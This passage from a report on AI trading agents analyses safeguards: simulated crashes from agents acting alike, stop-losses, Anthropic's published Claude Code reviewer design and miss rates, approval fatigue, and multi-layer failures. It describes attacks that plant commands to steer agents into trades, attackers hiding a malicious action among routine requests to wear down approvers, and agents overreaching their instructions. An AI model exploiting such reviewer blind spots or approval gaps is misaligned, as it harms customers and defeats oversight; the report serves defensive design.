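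Agents can also act alike without copying each other, because they run on similar models and read the same news. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated markets in which language models replaced conventional trading algorithms. The more capable the models were, the more their errors coincided. The models could make a market more stable, but not when they all relied on the same information. If that information was misleading, the market could become less stable than one of traders acting at random.

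*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* uses a simulation to estimate how few agents might cause a crash. The researchers first showed three language models a fake headline about an investigation into a company's accounts. One model sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in every case. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. The researchers then put agents that decided the same way into a simulated market. Each agent managed 300 shares worth $100 each and made a decision every four minutes.

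Without agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents based on one of the models, it caused a crash of at least 5% in 2% of runs, rising to 92% of runs with 200 agents and all runs with 300 or more. The pause that US exchanges apply to individual large stocks never started in 300 such runs with 200 or 400 agents. That pause compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents' orders arrived gradually enough to pull the average down too.

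Faster controls worked better. One control froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after the price fell sharply. With 400 agents, it cut the average fall from about 9.6% to 1.1%. A broker could apply it, since it depends only on prices, but it would sometimes interrupt normal trading. In a calm hour, it froze one model's agents 0.6 times on average and another's 2.4 times. Requiring a second source for the headline removed the agents' effect completely, but it did not help when someone else's selling started the fall.

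A loss limit that halted each agent after a 3% loss was less effective against the headline, because many agents sold before they had lost anything. When the researchers replaced it with a stop-loss, which sells the shares at the same threshold, the result was far worse. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price fell by more than half, as each wave of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds. A stop-loss may be reasonable for an individual investor, but it can harm everyone if enough accounts use one. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, also lists simultaneous stop-losses as a plausible source of volatility.

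The order and daily caps in the worked case would spread sales out, which can prevent a crash if there are not too many agents. In the simulation, splitting each sale into four orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400. Slow human approval could also spread sales out, by accident. When the agents' decision times varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 crashed it in 97%. The simulation did not include human approvers, who may take much longer than ten minutes to approve a sale.

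The simulated market was thin, and almost every agent saw the headline and held the same stock. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That is about 1% of the agentic accounts Robinhood reported in September, but those customers would all have to hold the same stock and use agents that make similar decisions. A customer can't prevent such a crash by tightening the limits on one account. A broker can see its own customers' orders but not those at other brokers. This is an example of what Reid and colleagues describe as failures beyond any single organisation's reach.

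### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer could catch some orders that pass every limit, such as an order for the wrong company. Anthropic has published the design of Claude Code's reviewer. It does not check edits to files within the user's project or actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. For every other action, a fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision without reasoning and errs towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about the actions the filter flagged and decides whether to block them.

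The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasoning or explanations, so the agent can't persuade it by claiming that the user has already agreed. The reviewer also doesn't see the web pages and files that the agent reads, which makes it harder for an attacker to reach the reviewer with a planted command.

If a customer writes "buy $500 of Ford" and the agent orders $500 of another company's stock, the reviewer can notice the difference. If the customer instead writes "invest $500 in something safe", the reviewer has no company name to compare with the order. The reviewer also can't check whether the agent chose the company after careful research or picked it from a fraudulent website.

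Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% figure is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, and the reviewer might also find those harder to catch.

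These tests did not involve trading. If their rates carried over to the agent that proposes 400 orders a day, the reviewer would wrongly block one or two good orders a day. Over 20 trading days, it would miss about 7 of the 40 harmful orders, or between 4 and 12 given the small sample. A person with the same catch rate as Anthropic's paid testers would miss about 35.

Developers can improve an automated reviewer for all its users at once. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's reviewer with synthetic examples, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the environment it protects. Its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These tests came after those in the table and used different examples, so the figures are not directly comparable. The reviewer is also now designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even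 if the user asks. The user can still switch the reviewer off or run the command personally.

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A trading agent that repeatedly tried to exceed its instructions could stop in the same way, and the customer would then answer one question about the agent's behaviour instead of 20 about separate orders.

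### Fewer and better human decisions

If limits and an automated reviewer handle routine orders, people can focus on plans, the limits, and actions that are unusual or hard to undo. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, so people seem willing to question them.

Suppose an agent proposes to move $12,000 from a technology fund into three named bond funds over two weeks. With a $1,000 order cap, this takes at least 12 sales and 12 purchases. The customer can approve the plan once instead of approving each order. The broker's software can then turn the plan into temporary limits that allow the agent to sell only the technology fund, buy only the three bond funds and spend no more than $12,000. These limits let the software catch a mistaken order for any other company, which it couldn't do without the information in the plan.

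Approving a plan works only if the software checks each order against it. If the customer approves a general description and the agent interprets it freely, the approval covers almost anything. The plan could also name the wrong fund, so the customer should see each fund's full name and the total amount before approving the plan.

A broker could decide which actions need separate approval by how hard they are to undo. Hsu and colleagues propose 12 classes of action for financial firms. Drafting a document is fully reversible and moving funds is irreversible, while changing access permissions can also amplify other risks. In the worked case, the customer might approve withdrawals, new payment recipients and changes to the agent's permissions, but let the agent make $500 purchases by itself. A share purchase is partly reversible, since the customer can sell the shares but may get a lower price.

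Singapore's authorities have proposed similar arrangements. A January 2026 framework for AI agents combines limits on their powers with human approval at significant checkpoints, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). In July, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a proposed design for finance. It would check each proposed action against a rulebook that can include the customer's own instructions, then deny the action, escalate it, execute it automatically or observe it, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains. The design is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

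Asking less often also makes it harder for an attacker to exhaust the approver. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the approver, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 routine actions as cover. When it sent 26%, the attack failed with fewer than about 100. With 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy, so a customer also needs a cap on how many requests the agent can make.

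The software's escalation rules now matter a great deal, and people may disagree about them. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of 125 coding actions as safe, but the cautious one rated only 45 that way. Real customers probably differ too, so a broker's default settings won't suit everyone.

### Testing whether approval works

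A broker or customer who relies on approval should test it. If a firm's logs show that people approve actions reflexively, Hsu and colleagues would have the firm classify the agent as one that acts on its own and asks for help when needed, even if its settings require approval for every action.

Three of the measures they propose are the time people take to decide, how often they reject proposals and how many deliberately wrong proposals they catch. Suppose two customers each approve 300 orders in a month:

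| Measure | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per order | 2 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Genuine orders rejected | 0 of 300 | 1 of 300 |
| Planted wrong orders caught | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The rejection rates are almost the same, so they reveal little about who checks more carefully. The decision times suggest that A doesn't read the orders, and the planted orders give much stronger evidence that B notices mistakes.

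Showing that a customer's catch rate is very high takes many more planted orders. A customer who catches 19 of 20 could still have a true catch rate as low as about 75%. The customer would have to catch 59 in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%. At one planted order a week, that takes more than a year, and planting them more often could teach the customer to expect them.

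Hsu and colleagues list other evidence worth collecting, including how often people edit a proposal and whether the prompt shows the proposal's consequences. They acknowledge that nobody has established which patterns in an approval log indicate careful review, or whether tests like these predict how people handle unusual cases in real work. A firm should therefore be cautious about treating any particular score as a pass.

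A customer who fails can keep approval switched on, but should set the other controls to limits that would be tolerable if nobody read the prompts. For customer A, this might mean cutting the order cap from $1,000 to $200.

### Redesign approval, replace it or limit the losses

The case for redesigning approval is strongest when orders are few and important. The customer knows things that no limit reflects, such as a plan to buy a house next year, and a good approval prompt can show how an order would affect the whole account. But even with the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, people approved about a quarter of unsafe requests.

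Replacing approval with automated review makes more sense when an agent sends hundreds of routine orders, because an automated reviewer does not tire, and one stopped 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. A broker using one would still need evidence from trading, since recognising a command that deletes files is very different from recognising an unsuitable investment.

Limiting losses requires less trust in anyone's judgement. Because automated review still misses some attacks, Willison (2026) wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a fully autonomous agent with tested ways to stop safely may be less risky than one that depends on an unreliable human. But tight limits also block useful actions. In the worked case, selling $20,000 of shares takes four days, which could be costly if the price is falling for good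 reason.

A simple calculation shows how much the size of a limit matters. Suppose an agent proposes two harmful orders a day, and each loses its full value if it gets through. The figures leave out the daily cap and use the error rates from coding:

| Reviewer | Order cap | Greatest average loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Person who catches 13.6% | $1,000 | $1,728 |
| Automated reviewer that catches 83% | $1,000 | $340 |
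| Person who catches 13.6% | $100 | $173 |

Cutting the cap to one-tenth of its size protects the customer more than using the better reviewer does. But a customer who needs to place $1,000 orders can't use the smaller cap, so the reviewer's accuracy matters more for them. Combining the automated reviewer with a $100 cap would reduce the greatest average loss to $34.

### Orders that fit the limits but not the customer's purpose

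Limits don't address the most important question, which is whether the customer wanted the order, but for shares the customer can often tolerate the resulting mistakes. Buying $500 of the wrong company may cost $50 to correct. If the agent keeps making such mistakes, the losses will eventually trigger the loss limit, even though the software never determines what the customer meant.

Payments are a harder case because a $900 payment to a fraudster falls under the $1,000 cap and may be impossible to recover. It makes sense to ask the customer to approve the first payment to each new recipient. Most payments would probably go to recipients the customer had already approved, so this would produce fewer prompts than requiring approval for every payment.

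An attacker can also profit from trades that stay within the limits. Suppose someone owns a thinly traded stock and plants a command that makes the agent buy it. The agent could spend $5,000 a day at prices that pass the collar, and the attacker could sell into that demand. A list of permitted stocks would stop this, and a cap on how much of the account can go into one company would limit the damage.

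Some purposes are too vague to turn into limits. If a customer asks for "a sensible retirement portfolio", a price collar can't detect whether the agent has misunderstood the request. A person has to review the portfolio as a whole, and is more likely to spot a misunderstanding that way than from a prompt to approve one $500 order.

### When several layers fail together

Adding controls helps less if one fault can disable several of them. Suppose a faulty data feed shows a $100 share at $1. The agent calculates that 500 shares will cost $500 and sends a market order. The approval prompt shows the same $500, and an order cap that uses the same feed lets the order through. The real cost is $50,000. At Citigroup, a failed price feed likewise corrupted both the figure the trader checked and the warning about the basket's total.

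The account balance would still stop this order if the broker calculated the order's cost using a price from another source. A maximum price would also stop it, because an order to pay no more than $1.03 a share would not execute. Controls that use separate data therefore add more protection than a second limit set from the same feed.

Human and automated reviewers can also miss the same things, as they appear to have done in Anthropic's experiment. An agent and a reviewer that run on similar models may misread an instruction in the same way. A fault in a shared platform can spread further. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a template that grants too much access, which would affect every agent built from it at once.

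Sometimes every layer works but an action takes a route that none of them covers, such as a payment card outside the broker's control or, at Citigroup, a London desk that lacked New York's basket limit. Hsu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the layers together.

The dedicated account is less exposed to shared faults than most of the other layers. Even if the customer approves everything and the automated reviewer misses every mistake, the agent can't spend more than the account holds. Automatic top-ups or borrowing would remove that limit.
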